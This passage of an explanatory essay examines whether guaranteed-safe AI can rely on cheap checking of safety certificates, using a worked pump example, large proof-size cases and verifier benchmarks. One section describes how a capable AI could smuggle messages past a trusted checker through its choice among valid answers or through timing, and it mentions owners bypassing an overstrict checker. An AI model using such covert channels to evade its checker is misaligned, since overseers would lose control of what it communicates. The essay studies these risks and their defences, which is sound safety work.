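# Whether guaranteed-safe AI can rely on cheap checking of safety certificates

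## What guaranteed-safe AI proposes and where it counts on cheap checking

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for using powerful AI systems without having to trust them. An AI may suggest an action, or a controller that will choose many actions, but the suggestion takes effect only if it comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety relative to a mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and gave it a common definition. Its case begins with the weakness of testing. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its public release. Tests can reveal that a system is unsafe, but passing them shows little about the inputs nobody tried. A proof covers all inputs, provided that someone can produce it and someone else has the resources to check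 it.

### World model, specification, verifier

Guaranteed-safe AI has three components. The world model describes mathematically what may happen after each action the AI takes. The safety specification states formally which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of a bad one. The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification in the world model. In the strongest designs, it also provides a certificate, which is data that a program can use to confirm the claim. Weaker designs give only estimates that approach the right answer as computation increases. The certificate need not come from a trusted source, so the verifier's job can be split between two programs. An untrusted AI, the proposer, supplies the action or controller with its certificate, and a small trusted program, the checker, accepts or rejects them.

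A simple kind of world model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, a set of choices in each state, and a list of possible next states with their probabilities for each choice. For example, the states of a large battery attached to an electricity grid might be empty, half full and full, and in each state the controller can charge, hold or discharge. Discharging from half full might lead to empty with probability 0.1 and leave the battery half full with probability 0.9. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and the choice, not on what happened earlier. Once a controller fixes a choice for every state, only chance determines what happens next, so one can calculate or bound the probability of ever running empty.

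Modellers often have no good basis for assigning probabilities. A town's demand for electricity tomorrow, for example, may depend on a strike, or on how people respond to the controller itself. A modeller can instead write down a set of possible behaviours. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The guarantee must then hold for every behaviour in the set. If the battery fails with probability one in ten thousand under one pattern of demand and one in a hundred under another, the guaranteed limit on the probability of failure can be no lower than one in a hundred. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using nondeterminism to model human beings in particular, because a highly accurate model of a person would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

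Their formal definition combines both kinds of uncertainty. With S for the set of states, A for actions and O for observations, a world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)),

where Δ stands for the probability distributions over what follows it, and P for sets of these. For each state and action, in other words, the model returns a set of distributions over what the AI observes next and where the world goes next. If every set has exactly one member and the AI observes the full state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. A safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if it lies in a permitted range. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, offers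 a sample specification: the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand.

### One action on its way through the gate

DNA synthesis is one application that Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind. Suppose an AI designs a sequence for a new enzyme and asks a synthesis machine to make it. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification limits the risk that the product could be used to make a pathogen or a toxin. The AI sends the checker the sequence and a certificate. The checker already holds the model and the specification, which human experts have audited, and checks the certificate line by line. The machine makes the sequence if every line follows and otherwise does nothing. After a rejection, the AI may submit a repaired certificate or a different sequence. In Dalrymple's design,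 the software responds to an invalid proof with a counterexample or an informative error message to guide the next attempt.

Doing nothing is not always safe. A moving car, for example, still needs a working controller. For such cases, Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state when the main controller loses its approval.

A refusal is weak evidence that a sequence is dangerous. The checker refuses harmful sequences, which have no valid certificate if the model is right, but it also refuses harmless ones when the AI can't find a certificate or the certificate would take too long to read for the order to still be useful. Certificates that are hard to find or slow to check therefore make the checker refuse more harmless sequences without letting more harmful ones through. If the checker refuses nearly everything, its owners can't use the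 AI and will be strongly tempted to bypass the checker.

The plan also calls for many more checks than the example of a single action suggests. Dalrymple wants AI systems to call the checker during training and revise their output until it passes, so every controller put into service requires a series of checks. Dalrymple and colleagues consider approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass again or shut down. They also hope that parties with little trust in each other will rely on certificates, much as states have relied on verification under nuclear treaties. That works only if each party has the resources to run the check itself.

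### The needle and the haystack

David Dalrymple published an early version of this division of labour in December 2022, before the approach was called guaranteed-safe AI. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he wrote as davidad, separated three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: learning a world model, planning against it, and acting in real time. Dalrymple conjectured that a formally verified algorithm could establish bounds on a trained AI's behaviour with the help of AI heuristics that could affect only "the checker's computational cost and not its correctness". In this version, the checker itself explores the model and uses the heuristics to decide where to look. Bad heuristics cannot produce a false verdict, but they can delay the correct one until it is no longer useful.

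*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) moves all of the search out of the proof-checker. It builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 doctoral thesis, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets its specification. The AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof-checker. The paper notes that a proof is a string of symbols, and that the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with the allowed length.

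Under exponential growth, each added unit of size multiplies the total. Two symbols can form 1,024 strings of length 10 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ of length 100, and a computer trying a billion strings a second would need about 40 trillion years to try all those of length 100. Under polynomial growth, the total rises only as a fixed power of the size. The square of 100 is 10,000, and the same computer would get through that many steps in ten microseconds. As a rough rule, computer scientists consider polynomial growth practical and exponential growth impractical. Finding a proof by blind search takes exponential time, but checking one is well within polynomial time. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in linear time, so doubling the length of a proof doubles the time needed to check it.

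In the tenth footnote of the 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues write that discovering an algorithm together with a proof that it complies is like finding a needle in a haystack, whereas one can verify the find "with just a few hundred lines of human-written code". The footnote belongs to a ranking of verifiers from level 0 to level 10. At level 9 the verifier gives a sound bound on the probability of failure. Level 10 adds the requirement that the proof be concise enough for humans to read, understand and check. According to the footnote, level 9 is enough for formal proofs because people need to understand only the checker. This seems right as a point about trust. But level 9 doesn't require the proof to be concise, and the needle comparison gives no reason to think it would be. In the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann still relies on certificates that take far less work to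 check than to find.

Metamath is the best example of proof checking that takes little computation. Each step of a proof names an earlier theorem and the expressions to substitute for its variables. The checker makes the substitution, compares the result with what the proof needs at that point, and confirms that certain variables have stayed distinct, all without searching for anything. The main library holds over 40,000 proofs by Metamath's own count. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) reports checking a translation of the whole library in about 195 milliseconds, when it held some 34,000 proofs. Carneiro designed his checker to treat the proof file as possibly malicious, and guaranteed-safe AI needs to treat its proposer's output the same way.

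### Four costs, and a short program with a long file to read

The needle comparison covers the work of finding a certificate and checking it, but omits two other requirements. Somebody must write the world model and the specification before there is anything to prove, and the certificate must be short enough for the proposer to write out, somebody to store and the checker to read. A plan can fail on any one of these four. The checker's few hundred lines of code measure only how much software people have to trust, since a 300-line program can read a file of any size.

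*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) describes a proof that took more computation to check than the problem took to solve. The problem is to find the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with five colours so that no a, b and c with a + b = c all share a colour. The answer is 160. A list of 160 colours is enough to show that 160 is possible. A computer can find such a list in under a minute, and a person can easily check it by hand. The proof that no colouring reaches 161 fills more than two petabytes, or two million gigabytes. The program that checked it had its own machine-checked proof of correctness, so its result could be trusted. Solving the problem took over 14 CPU years (one CPU year is one processor working for a year), and checking the proof took a little more than 36, about two and a half times as much.

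Safety claims are the harder kind to certify. A single run that ends badly shows that a system is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every such run or bounding their combined probability. Safety certificates still need not be enormous. Many of Metamath's theorems have short proofs that cover infinitely many cases, because somebody found a general argument. Heule's proof records a search through cases, and a much shorter proof may exist. But his result does show that a small, trustworthy checker doesn't guarantee a small certificate or a check that takes little compute.

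A certificate can often be made shorter at the expense of more checking time, or the reverse. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that every division of the whole numbers into two parts leaves some triple with a² + b² = c² inside one part. The proof ran to almost 200 terabytes, but it was compressed into a 68-gigabyte certificate, roughly three thousand times smaller. Anyone can rebuild the full proof from this certificate, though doing so takes extra work. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) rechecked the result by first converting the proof to a more detailed format, which spared the checker some reasoning but increased the proof's size from 175 to 389 terabytes. The formally verified checker never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, but it needed 2,608 CPU days, compared with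 508 for solving the problem and 871 for the conversion.

Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract world model can make verification easier, with some loss of accuracy. At the other extreme, they consider models proved faithful to the basic laws of physics, which they expect would take an immense amount of computation to produce and verify.

Carneiro, whose checker is among the fastest, warned that checking speed will become the final bottleneck as proofs grow. He observed that people can split up the work of writing proofs and store the results, but if they store the results of checking, they must also trust the storage system.

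His checker and the 300-line one both run in time roughly linear in the length of the certificate, so the speed of a check depends on how that length grows with the model. A model of a hundred independent switches can be described on one page but has 2¹⁰⁰ joint states. If one general argument covers them all, the check may take milliseconds, but if the certificate needs an entry for every state, the same short program would take 40 trillion years at a billion entries a second.

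## A safety certificate for a small random system, worked through

A certificate with one entry for every state is easy to write out for a system with four states. In this invented example, a pump has to empty a tank, and at the start of each hour it is normal, degraded, failed or safely finished. From normal, it finishes within the hour with probability 0.90, stays normal with probability 0.08 and degrades with probability 0.02. From degraded, it finishes with probability 0.90 and fails with probability 0.10. A failed or finished pump stays as it is. The safety specification requires that a pump starting in normal have at most a 0.0025 probability of ever failing.

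The model is small enough to calculate the true probability, p, directly. The pump degrades with probability 0.02, after which it fails with probability 0.10. It returns to its starting state with probability 0.08, and from there the probability is again p. So p = 0.08p + 0.02 × 0.10, which gives p = 0.002/0.92, or about 0.00217, and the specification holds.

The checker doesn't have to solve that equation. Instead, the proposer supplies a number V for each state:

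V(normal) = 0.0025, V(degraded) = 0.1, V(failed) = 1, V(finished) = 0.

The checker confirms that no number is negative, that V(failed) is 1 and that V(normal) is within the limit. It then confirms that V does not rise on average from any state over the next hour. To get the average, it multiplies each possible next value by its probability and adds up the results:

- from normal: 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 0.0025 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.0022, which is at most 0.0025;
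- from degraded: 0.90 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.1, which is at most 0.1.

The failed and finished states pass automatically because they never change. Mathematicians call a random quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale, so a V that passes these tests is a supermartingale certificate. V(normal) is a little higher than the true probability, which does no harm. If a proposer wrote V(normal) = 0.002 instead, the certificate would fail because the average next value would be higher, at 0.00216.

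### Why the starting value bounds the probability of failure

Suppose the pump starts in the normal state, and take the average of V after n hours over everything that might have happened by then. This average is 0.0025 at the start, 0.0022 after one hour, and 0.002176 after two. It can never go up, because V does not rise on average from any single state, and the overall average is a weighted mix of those cases. So it is always at most 0.0025.

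The same average limits the probability pₙ that the pump has failed by hour n. The runs that have failed contribute pₙ × 1 to the average, and all the others contribute zero or more, so pₙ is at most the average, which is at most V(normal). As n grows, pₙ rises towards the probability of ever failing. Since pₙ never exceeds 0.0025, that probability can't exceed 0.0025 either.

This proof doesn't depend on the system having four states or on the job ending by some deadline. It reduces a claim about infinitely many possible histories to one inequality per state and a check of the starting value.

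### Adding a choice

Now give the controller a second action in the normal state, "run fast". The pump then finishes with probability 0.85, stays normal with probability 0.05 and degrades with probability 0.10. The average next value is

0.85 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.0025 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.010125,

or about 0.0101. This exceeds 0.0025, so the checker refuses the action. It is right to do so, since even one fast hour followed by gentle running carries a risk of about 0.0101, four times the limit.

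The general rule for a Markov decision process is

V(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) for every state s that is not bad and every choice a left open there,

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that choice a leads from s to s′. As before, V must be 1 on bad states, never negative, and within the limit at the start. If the controller always runs the pump gently, only the gentle action has to pass. But suppose a human operator can also press a "fast" button, which the modeller treats as nondeterminism. Then both actions must pass, and no certificate can meet the limit of 0.0025. V(normal) = 0.011 passes for both, which guarantees a risk of at most about one in 90.

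Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this rule for a controller facing an adversarial environment in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games*. The inequality must hold for every action the environment can take, but if the controller chooses its actions at random, it need only hold on average over them. The pump's certificate has some slack, 0.0022 against 0.0025, so the controller could run the pump fast with a probability of up to about 3.7 percent each hour and still pass.

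The system's remaining freedom depends on which valid certificate the proposer supplies. In an example from Baier and colleagues, a robot must avoid getting stuck with probability at least 0.75. At a fork, it can take either a safe path or a risky one on which it gets stuck half the time. A certificate that gives the fork a value of 0.25 lets the robot take the risky path up to half the time, while one that gives it a value of 0 allows only the safe path. Both certificates prove that the requirement is met, so an action may be refused because the certificate is stricter than necessary rather than because the action is dangerous.

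The rule also covers failure rates that engineers know only within a range. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) treats the unknown rate as part of the state, so the inequality must hold for every value the rate might take. If the gentle pump degraded with a probability anywhere between 0.02 and 0.03, and finished correspondingly less often, V(normal) = 0.0025 would no longer pass, but 0.0035 would.

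### When a certificate exists, and how short it can be

For a finite model, a true bound always has a certificate, because the worst-case probabilities of failure themselves satisfy the inequalities. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) derives a complete set of certificates from Farkas' lemma. The lemma states that if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them is a contradiction, so the weights prove that no solution exists. A certificate that the risk stays below a limit under every controller is a list like V, with one number per state. A certificate that some controller keeps the risk below the limit has one number for each pair of state and action.

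For the pump under gentle running, these numbers can be the expected hours spent in each state, about 1.087 in normal and 0.0217 in degraded. Multiplying 0.0217 by the 0.10 chance of failure gives 0.00217 again. In both cases the checker only has to test linear inequalities.

A proposer may want a more informative certificate, such as the smallest part of the model that is enough to establish the claim, but this is much harder to find. For claims that a probability is at least some amount, Funke and colleagues showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a part with at most k states is enough, even for models without choices or loops. No polynomial-time method is known for any NP-complete problem. In their tests on models without choices, exact searches hit the half-hour time limit almost every time, although faster methods often found fairly small parts. A certificate with an entry for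 every state may therefore be easy to find but very hard to shorten as far as possible.

### Why "the job will be finished" needs a further argument

A pump that is switched on but does nothing never fails. Its controller waits in the normal state forever, and V passes the check because its average next value equals its present value. A safety certificate therefore doesn't show whether the tank gets emptied. To show that it does, the proposer needs a lower bound on the probability of finishing.

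Reversing the inequality to certify success can accept false claims. Let W be 1 on finished and 0 on failed, and require that W never falls on average. The waiting controller meets this requirement with W(normal) = 1, since the next value is always 1, yet the pump never finishes. The rule fails here because it allows the controller to put off success for ever. The upper bound on failure avoids this problem because putting off failure for ever is safe.

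*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) closes the gap with a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. The finished state has rank 0. Every other state with a finite rank must have, under each choice left open, at least one possible next state with a lower rank. Any state for which W claims a positive chance of finishing needs a finite rank. The waiting controller fails this test because the normal state leads only to itself, so it has no next state with a lower rank.

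Under gentle running, normal and degraded can both have rank 1, since each may lead straight to finished. W(degraded) = 0.9 and W(normal) = 0.9975 then pass, because the average next value from normal is 0.9 + 0.08 × 0.9975 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.9978, which is above 0.9975. In a finite model, the ranks ensure there is always some minimum chance of reaching the goal within a fixed number of steps, so the system can't stay forever in states where W is positive and ends up either at the goal or where W is 0. Since W never falls on average, its starting value is a lower bound on the chance of reaching the goal.

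The averaging step, applied to all states at once, turns one list of values into another, and a list it leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. The true probabilities are always the smallest fixed point, but there may be larger ones, such as the waiting controller's W(normal) = 1. If the step raises no value in a list, that list lies at or above the smallest fixed point, so it gives a valid upper bound. A list in which the step lowers no value is only guaranteed to lie at or below the largest fixed point, which may exceed the true probabilities, so a lower bound also needs the ranks to rule out the false fixed points.

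If the probabilities are unknown, no number of sample runs can by itself certify that a system will reach its goal with probability 1, according to *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026), because a transition too rare to appear in the samples might still trap it. If engineers also know a minimum probability for every transition that can occur, they can again produce an easily checked certificate, based on the expected time to reach the goal. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) extends certificates for known models to several goals at once and to richer requirements about behaviour over time.

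### Checking time against solving time

A program checks V in a single pass over the model's list of transitions, doing one multiplication for each. Value iteration, a common way to solve such models, repeats much the same pass until the values settle. If the pump stayed normal with probability 0.999 each hour, each pass would remove only a thousandth of the remaining error. Reducing the error by a factor of a million would then take about 13,800 passes, while checking the answer would still take one.

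Checking a certificate takes less arithmetic than finding one, but the saving is much smaller than in problems that require a blind search. Once a Markov decision process is written out state by state, linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear inequalities, solves it in polynomial time. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) calls this "not particularly comforting", because the algorithms with that guarantee are impractical for most such models. Other methods usually do better in practice, and they don't need a blind search either.

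Chatterjee and colleagues measured the computation needed both to produce certificates and to check them. They proved their rules correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used it to generate a checker that is also proved correct. They also modified Storm, a widely used solver for probabilistic models, to produce certificates whose upper and lower bounds differ by at most one part in a million. With a limit of 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory per run, Storm produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 test cases with at least one of two methods.

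With exact arithmetic, a run that produced a certificate usually took no more than twice as long as an ordinary one. With faster approximate arithmetic, it took about 1.5 to 4 times as long. Approximate arithmetic also caused many invalid certificates until the researchers adjusted the method. In the pump example, both sides of the inequality for degraded equal 0.1, so a solver that rounds V(degraded) down in the last digit produces an invalid certificate. During development, failed checks helped the researchers find bugs in Storm.

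The verified checker usually finished within a few seconds on models of up to about 100,000 states, and within 30 seconds on models of up to about a million. Finding certificates usually took under a minute on models of up to 100,000 states, but the search usually ran out of time above ten million. Adding the verified check roughly doubled the total running time of the exact method, so in this implementation checking took about as long as solving. Some cases that had finished without the check ran out of time or memory with it.

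Much of that computation went into reading the files, which better engineering should make faster. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes a binary file format for probabilistic models that Storm and other leading tools now support, and reports that the older text formats are very inefficient for large models. One of these tools can use such a file directly in memory after a strict validator has checked it for errors that an attacker might exploit. Chatterjee and colleagues verified their checker, but not the code that builds the list of states from a shorter description or the code that reads the list in.

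A solver that has been proved correct can be used without certificates. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a solver correct down to the low-level code that the computer compiles. Excluding the time to build the model, the solver was about as fast as comparable unverified solvers on 49 test cases with between one million and 100 million states, and every run finished within ten minutes. When the model fits in memory, this weakens the case for having an untrusted system propose certificates, because an AI could suggest a controller without any proof and a trusted solver could calculate how risky it is.

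Kohlen and colleagues considered a certificate checker as an alternative and noted that it would also have to read the whole model, which might fundamentally limit its speed. For one pump, the model is only a few lines long, but a state-by-state list for a hundred pumps would be even longer than the one for a hundred switches, and neither a solver nor a checker could process it.

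## How checking an action differs from checking a theorem

A program can check a proof about infinitely many numbers in milliseconds without listing them, so perhaps it could check a proof about a hundred pumps without listing their joint states. Advocates of guaranteed-safe AI expect something similar. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, answered its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In a comment on the post, Steve Omohundro called proof checking "a simple and cheap operation". He is right about most mathematical theorems because of how proof assistants work.

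### What a small kernel does

A proof assistant is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. People and AI systems may find their proofs by any method, but in assistants such as Isabelle and Coq every theorem must pass through the kernel, a short piece of code that applies the basic rules of logic. A bug outside the kernel may make the assistant reject a valid proof, but it can't make the assistant accept a false theorem.

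Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example of mechanical checking that is small enough to follow by hand. Take two statements, x and y, and four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

No assignment of true and false to x and y satisfies all four conditions, and the proof takes two more lines. Line 5 is "x, from 1 and 2". The program checks it by setting x to false. Condition 1 then requires y to be true and condition 2 requires it to be false, so x must be true. Line 6 is "contradiction, from 5, 3 and 4". Since x is true, condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 requires it to be false.

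The numbers after "from" are hints that point the checker to the earlier lines it needs, so it doesn't have to search for them. According to *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), checking time with hints is proportional to the number of hints in the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* compared checkers on 280 proofs. A checker that had the hints in the right order checked them all in 14 minutes, while a leading checker that had to search for the lines itself took more than a day. However, somebody has to compute the hints first, and they make the file longer.

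A proof's length is a poor guide to its checking time if a single step can contain a computation. One line can state that a program returns "true" on certain data, whether the program runs for a second or a year. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) compares two ways of bringing large proofs into Lean, another proof assistant. An existing tool that replays every line in the kernel ran out of memory on a 63-megabyte certificate. Szeider's tool hands the certificate to a checking program that has been proved correct in Lean. The program runs as compiled code, and Lean records the result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the run. The same certificate took about three seconds of processor time with this tool, but users must trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

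A safety certificate could look short for the same reason. "V does not rise on average from any state" fits on one line, but a system of a hundred switches has too many states to check one by one.

### Proofs of hundreds of terabytes

Some theorems have no known short proof. SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy lists of conditions like the four above, can prove such theorems by working through very many cases. In the Pythagorean triples problem, Heule and colleagues found that the numbers up to 7,824 can be split into two parts, neither containing a triple, and a computer can check such a split in a second. Ruling out every split of the numbers up to 7,825 took about 35,000 CPU hours and produced the proof of almost 200 terabytes. A program that had not been proved correct took another 16,000 CPU hours to check it, and the later check by a formally verified program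 took longer than the solving.

Heule used 20.5 CPU years to add hints to the proof for Schur number five and 15.6 to run the verified check. The hints increased the compressed proof's size from 0.88 to 2.18 petabytes.

Heule and colleagues could only compress the Pythagorean proof to 14 terabytes with the best general-purpose tools. Their 68-gigabyte certificate stores only how they split the problem into cases. The solver has to regenerate everything else, which takes about 13,000 CPU hours.

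The larger improvement came when a solver called CaDiCaL began to write the hints as it worked. Heule and Scheucher (2024), in *Happy Ending*, used it to prove that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. They fed the proof straight from the solver into a verified checker, so they never had to store it. Szeider solved the problem again in 2026 and checked 174 terabytes of certificates in the same way, with no failures. Checking took an estimated 21 percent of the solving time. The largest theorem that Szeider carried all the way into Lean is that every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 312 in red and blue contains either three evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones. Solving took 4,045 CPU hours, and checking 25.9 terabytes of certificates took 1,087.

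A checker for such a stream needs little memory, because a solver discards most intermediate results soon after using them. In one 491-gigabyte certificate, no more than 0.2 percent of the lines were in use at any time. Szeider's tool periodically cleared the other lines from memory, which reduced its peak memory from 23 gigabytes to 3.7 but used 45 percent more processor time.

Verified checkers no longer have to be much slower than unverified ones. Philipp's AI agents wrote a checker together with its correctness proof, and it was as fast as the fastest unverified checker on one processor thread and faster on eight. The project also found errors in three existing proof checkers, including drat-trim, the program Heule had used to add hints. Heule's result doesn't depend on drat-trim being correct, because a verified checker examined drat-trim's output.

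These advances make each line faster to check and remove the need to store it, but they don't shorten the proof. If every added switch doubles the length of a certificate, a checker that is ten times faster can handle about three more switches. Streaming also makes it harder for parties who distrust each other to check a result, because once the stream has passed, a second party has to solve the problem again, which takes several times as much computation as the check. Even a stored proof can become unavailable. Szeider reports that the link to the 68-gigabyte Pythagorean archive was dead by August 2026.

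### What changes when the claim is about an action

A dozen lines of code generate the conditions for Schur number five, and a person can read those lines to check that they pose the right problem. A claim that an action keeps the probability of harm below one in ten thousand, from a given state in a given world model, takes much longer to state because it includes the model. If the model is a list of states, the checker must read the list before starting on the proof. A compact description shortens the claim, but the proof must then cover everything the description implies. Whatever form the model takes, the code that reads it must be trusted. Szeider points out that a fault in the code that reads in the conditions could yield a true theorem about the wrong problem.

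A theorem needs checking only once and has no deadline, but proposed actions keep coming, and some, such as braking a car, can't wait. The verified checker that Chatterjee and colleagues built for Markov decision processes took up to 30 seconds on models of about a million states. At 30 seconds per action, one machine could approve 2,880 actions a day, which may be enough for orders of synthetic DNA but is too slow for steering. More processors can shorten the wait when the parts of a certificate are independent, as the inequalities for V are, but they don't reduce the total computation per action.

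A theorem also stays proved, whereas a change in the world model can invalidate a safety certificate. Suppose a worn seal raises the degraded pump's hourly chance of failing from 0.10 to 0.20. The old value V(degraded) = 0.1 no longer passes, so the proposer raises it to 0.2. But now the average next value from normal is 0.08 × 0.0025 + 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.0042, which is above 0.0025. V(normal) has to rise to about 0.0044, and the pump no longer meets its limit. Changing one line of the model can therefore affect every state from which the system might reach the state that line describes. But if engineers only rule out a behaviour that the old model allowed, the old certificate remains valid because it already covers all the remaining behaviours.

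A new observation can also invalidate an approval that relied on the pump being normal. If a sensor shows that the original pump is degraded, the table of values is still correct, but the bound it gives from the degraded state is 0.1.

Dalrymple and colleagues show why an approval should not last too long. If the model's probability of being wrong is at most ε at each step, confidence in a plan proved safe for n steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90 percent for 100 steps and 37 percent for 1,000. Shorter approvals are therefore more trustworthy and often easier to prove, but they require more frequent checks.

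Mathematicians can also choose which problems to work on. Metamath's library contains only theorems that somebody has managed to prove. Heule and colleagues first estimated that the Pythagorean problem would take 300,000 CPU hours, then cut this to 35,000 by tuning their solver to it by hand. Heule thinks Schur number six might be beyond any computational method, and mathematicians are free to leave it alone. An electricity grid's controller has to deal with whatever storm arrives, and can't spend months tuning a solver to it.

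An AI can choose between actions even when it can't choose its situation, which weakens this contrast. It may propose the action with the easiest proof rather than the one with the best expected result. Engineers can also design the grid so that proofs are easy to find. Omohundro stresses that guaranteed-safe AI is about designing systems, using simplified models as every engineering discipline does. But these approaches only help if nearly every situation has at least one useful action whose certificate the AI can find in time.

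### Proving that an answer is the only one

If 1,024 different answers would pass the check, an AI can send a ten-bit message through its choice of answer. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI worry that a highly capable system could smuggle harmful information or instructions past the checker this way. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then convey at most one bit per question, by answering or declining to answer.

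The first proof shows R(x), meaning that the proposed answer x meets the requirement R. The second must show that x is the only such answer, so that for every y, if R(y) then y = x. This is a claim about all the alternatives, like the claim that no colouring reaches 161. Heule counted 2,447,113,088 valid lists of 160 colours for the Schur problem, so the choice of list could carry about 31 bits, or nearly four letters of text. Asking for the valid list that comes first in alphabetical order would make the answer unique. Its colours would be as easy to check as before, but the AI would also have to prove that no earlier list is valid.

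Safety specifications usually allow many answers on purpose. The pump's controller could run fast with any probability up to about 3.7 percent an hour and still meet its limit, so no controller can be proved to be the only one that does. To single one out, the designers would have to ask for the best controller by some added criterion, such as finishing as soon as possible on average. The certificate would then have to show that no other controller does as well. Philipp lists "optimal" with "unsatisfiable" as solver answers that nobody can confirm just by looking at them.

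Where uniqueness is too hard to prove, Ammann suggests a weaker requirement, limiting the entropy of the AI's choice, meaning the average amount of information it can carry. This can take much less work. A battery controller that can select only eight charging levels sends at most three bits per decision, and nobody has to prove anything about the alternatives. But the bits can add up to as many as 3,000 over a thousand decisions. A commenter on Ammann's post noted that an AI might also send information through the time it takes to answer, which a proof about the answer wouldn't prevent. Another asked what fraction of economically valuable work allows proofs of both soundness and uniqueness. The fraction is probably small for design and writing, which rarely have only one good answer.

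### Certifying a controller once

The best answer to the problem of repeated checks is to do most of the work in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse specifications and verification methods across many AI systems, so that each new system takes much less work to verify. The pump shows how this might work for individual actions. Before the pump goes into service, a checker tests V on the whole model and confirms that every state the pump can reach has at least one action that passes. After that, the checker needs to test only one inequality to approve an action. If the AI proposes running fast from normal, for example, the checker looks up three values in a table and rejects the proposal. The table depends only on the model and the specification, so a new AI can use it without another full check.

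At run time, the computation needed to check an action depends on the number of possible next states, not on the size of the whole model. One pump that is running normally has three possible states an hour later, so the check is trivial. A hundred such pumps have 3¹⁰⁰ possible joint states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The checker could not evaluate even a single inequality over that many states unless V had a form that allowed averaging over one pump at a time.

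The advance check must also cover every situation the controller might meet, whereas a certificate for one action may need to cover only the near future. Suppose certifying the whole model takes 1,000 hours and checking a single action separately takes 30 seconds. Certifying the whole model saves time only after 120,000 actions, or 83 days at one action a minute. If the model changes every month, separate checks take less time overall.

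The system also needs a monitor to detect when its model no longer fits, so that a backup controller can take over. A monitor can detect a dead sensor at once, but a change in how often rare events happen takes much longer to detect. If a failure that used to happen once in 10,000 hours becomes twice as common, the next 10,000 hours will contain, on average, only one extra failure, which could easily be chance.

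Certifying in advance suits pumps, batteries and grids, which operate under variations of the same conditions for years. It helps less with newly designed enzymes, because each new sequence needs its own safety assessment. Omohundro says he and Tegmark had in mind a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a permitted list, drawn up, for example, by a biosafety board. Looking up a sequence takes almost no effort, but an AI with a new enzyme would have to wait for the board to approve it.

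## What complexity theory says about certificates for large models

One page can describe a station with 30 of the pumps from the earlier example. The page needs to give the transition probabilities for one pump and a few lines on how the pumps share power and drains. Each pump can be in four states, so the station has 4³⁰ joint states, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A certificate with an eight-byte number for each joint state would fill about nine exabytes, thousands of times as much as Heule's proof for Schur number five. A checker reading a billion numbers a second would take 36 years to read it. Checking the inequalities would take even longer. The inequality for the state where all pumps are running normally averages over 3³⁰ next states, about 2 × 10¹⁴, and would alone take more than two days at that rate.

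If the pumps don't affect one another, the proposer can build a much shorter certificate by combining separate ones for each pump. If they do, it isn't obvious that a short certificate exists. Questions like this belong to complexity theory, which studies how the time, memory or proof length that a problem needs grows with the length of its description.

### Short proofs of danger, long proofs of safety

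We first ignore probabilities and ask only whether the station can flood within 24 hours. If it can, an engineer can prove it by writing down one run that ends in a flood. The run gives the state of 30 pumps at the start and after each hour, 750 entries in all, and a program can confirm in microseconds that the model allows every step. If the station can't flood, the proof has to cover every possible run.

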